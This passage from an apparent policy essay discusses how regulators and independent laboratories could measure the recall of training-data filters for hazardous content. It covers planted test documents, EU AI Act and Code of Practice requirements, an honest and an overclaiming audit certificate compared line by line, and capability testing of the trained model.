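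A failure is more informative, because a filter that misses 20 of the 59 has a serious weakness, whatever its recall on everything else. The best planted documents would therefore come from several groups of experts who haven't seen the filter and who write in different languages and formats. The model protocol accepts synthetic examples from the requesting party, and The Future Society and IEEE suggest using the 500 examples for documents that are rare but important. However, those examples are for training the search, and a developer that trains its filter on planted documents needs new ones for the test.

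Planting documents also creates risks. Somebody has to write or collect dangerous material, and the developer must delete every planted document before training, including those the filter missed. The planted documents also mustn't stand out, because if they all lack a web address or share a language model's style, the filter might detect those traits instead of the hazardous content.

Outsiders can also use planted documents to test the people or models that label the random sample. If the labellers recognise 180 of 200, their sensitivity on such documents is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 94%. The regulator could then require a larger sample to make up for what the labellers overlook. However, the documents the filter missed may be harder to recognise than the planted ones.

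### What current rules ask

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to describe their filtering but not to measure it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must cover how the developer cleaned and filtered the data, how many data points there were, and how it detected unsuitable sources. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for that summary, which can list the main datasets and describe the other sources in prose. A regulator could compare this list with the sources a developer says it filtered.

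The most detailed demands are in a code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

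The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists training-data filtering as one possible safety measure, so signatories may choose others. Its example is filtering out data that could teach a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, rather than hazardous knowledge. Signatories must report to the EU's AI Office on each model, describing their safety measures, how these meet the code's requirements, and their limitations. Low or unmeasured recall seems to be such a limitation, but the reporting requirements don't include a recall estimate.

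The code is much more specific about testing the finished model. The more a company relies on a safety measure, the more thoroughly it must test that measure, including against attempts to undo it by fine-tuning. Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. Some of these provisions could support an audit of recall. For example, evaluators are to receive relevant training data where appropriate. But the code considers 20 business days enough for most evaluations, and labelling millions of documents could take much longer.

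The Commission has also had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls, meaning product withdrawals. The first two could help a regulator check a recall estimate. A product recall could stop a company from distributing a model's weights but couldn't delete the copies people already have.

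### Two certificates

Suppose a corpus holds 400 million web documents, about 4,000 of them hazardous, and an independent laboratory tests the filter with the quantile rule. The statistics could support a certificate like this:

1. We tested the filter on the 400 million web documents whose hashes are attached. We did not test the academic papers or the fine-tuning data.
2. We counted a document as hazardous if at least two of three outside experts judged that it met the attached definition.
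3. After the developer had finalised the filter, we drew random documents from the unfiltered corpus until we had found 59 hazardous ones. This took 6.6 million documents. A language model read them all, and the experts judged those it flagged without knowing what the filter had done.
4. The filter had removed all 59. We conclude with 95% confidence that it removed at least 95% of the hazardous documents that our labelling process can recognise.
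5. Our labelling process recognised 180 of 200 planted documents. We do not know how well it recognises other kinds.
6. This was the only test of this filter or any earlier version.
7. We do not know what a model trained on the remaining documents can do.

A certificate based on the same work could also claim far too much:

1. We screened our training data for hazardous content.
2. Hazardous content means anything that could help someone build a weapon.
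3. Experts validated the filter on millions of documents.
4. More than 99.999% of the remaining documents are safe, so the filter is more than 99.999% effective.
5. The process also recognised 90% of planted documents, which confirms that it works on hazardous content of every kind.
6. The filter passed its final test.
7. Models trained on this data cannot help anyone build a weapon.

In line 1, the second certificate refers to "our training data" without limits, so a reader would assume it includes the papers and the fine-tuning data. The hashes in the first certificate also let a regulator check that the developer trained on the corpus the laboratory tested.

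**Line 2.** Nobody applied the broad definition, though it sounds stricter. It could include an ordinary chemistry textbook, which the experts would not have counted. Recall under one definition is weak evidence of recall under another.

**Line 3.** Experts read only the documents that the language model flagged, not millions of documents. The second certificate also omits how the laboratory chose the documents and whether the experts knew the filter's decisions.

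The 99.999% in line 4 is one minus elusion, and hazardous documents are so rare here that a filter that removed nothing could score almost the same. The 95% recall in the first certificate is calculated from the hazardous documents alone. That certificate's 95% confidence means that a filter with recall below 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so a regulator that tested 100 such filters should still expect a few to pass.

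**Line 5.** The planted documents tested the labelling process only on kinds of document that somebody had thought to plant, so they can't confirm that it recognises every kind. Even among these, it missed 20 of the 200, which is why line 4 of the first certificate covers only recognisable documents.

**Line 6.** "Final test" leaves room for any number of failed ones.

**Line 7.** The test measured which documents the filter removed, not what a model can learn from the rest.

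### Testing the finished model

Capability tests can supply the evidence missing from line 7. Evaluators ask the model hazardous questions or have it attempt parts of a dangerous task, then compare its results with those of an unfiltered model or human experts. They should test a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals can hide what a model knows. For this reason, the European Commission chapter provides for evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

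They should also fine-tune the model on hazardous text and measure how much training it needs to reach a given score, because a few missed documents can make a skill much quicker to relearn, as they did in the chess experiments.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, particularly when they disagree:

| | Tests find no dangerous capability | Tests find a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
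| **High estimated recall** | The filter may have worked | Harmless text or a few important missed documents taught it, or the definition was too narrow |
| **Low estimated recall** | The model may be too weak to learn from the missed documents, or the tests may be too easy | The missed documents probably contributed |

If recall is low but the model shows no sign of danger, the developer might be able to release it but shouldn't assume that the same corpus will be safe for a larger model. If recall is high and the model is still dangerous, further filtering under the same definition may not help much. The developer would first have to find out which documents the model learned the capability from.

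One practical advantage of a recall estimate is that the developer can get it before training. If the filter fails, the developer can improve it and arrange a new test before paying for a training run. A capability test on the full-size model comes after the company has spent that money, when it has more reason to accept a doubtful result.
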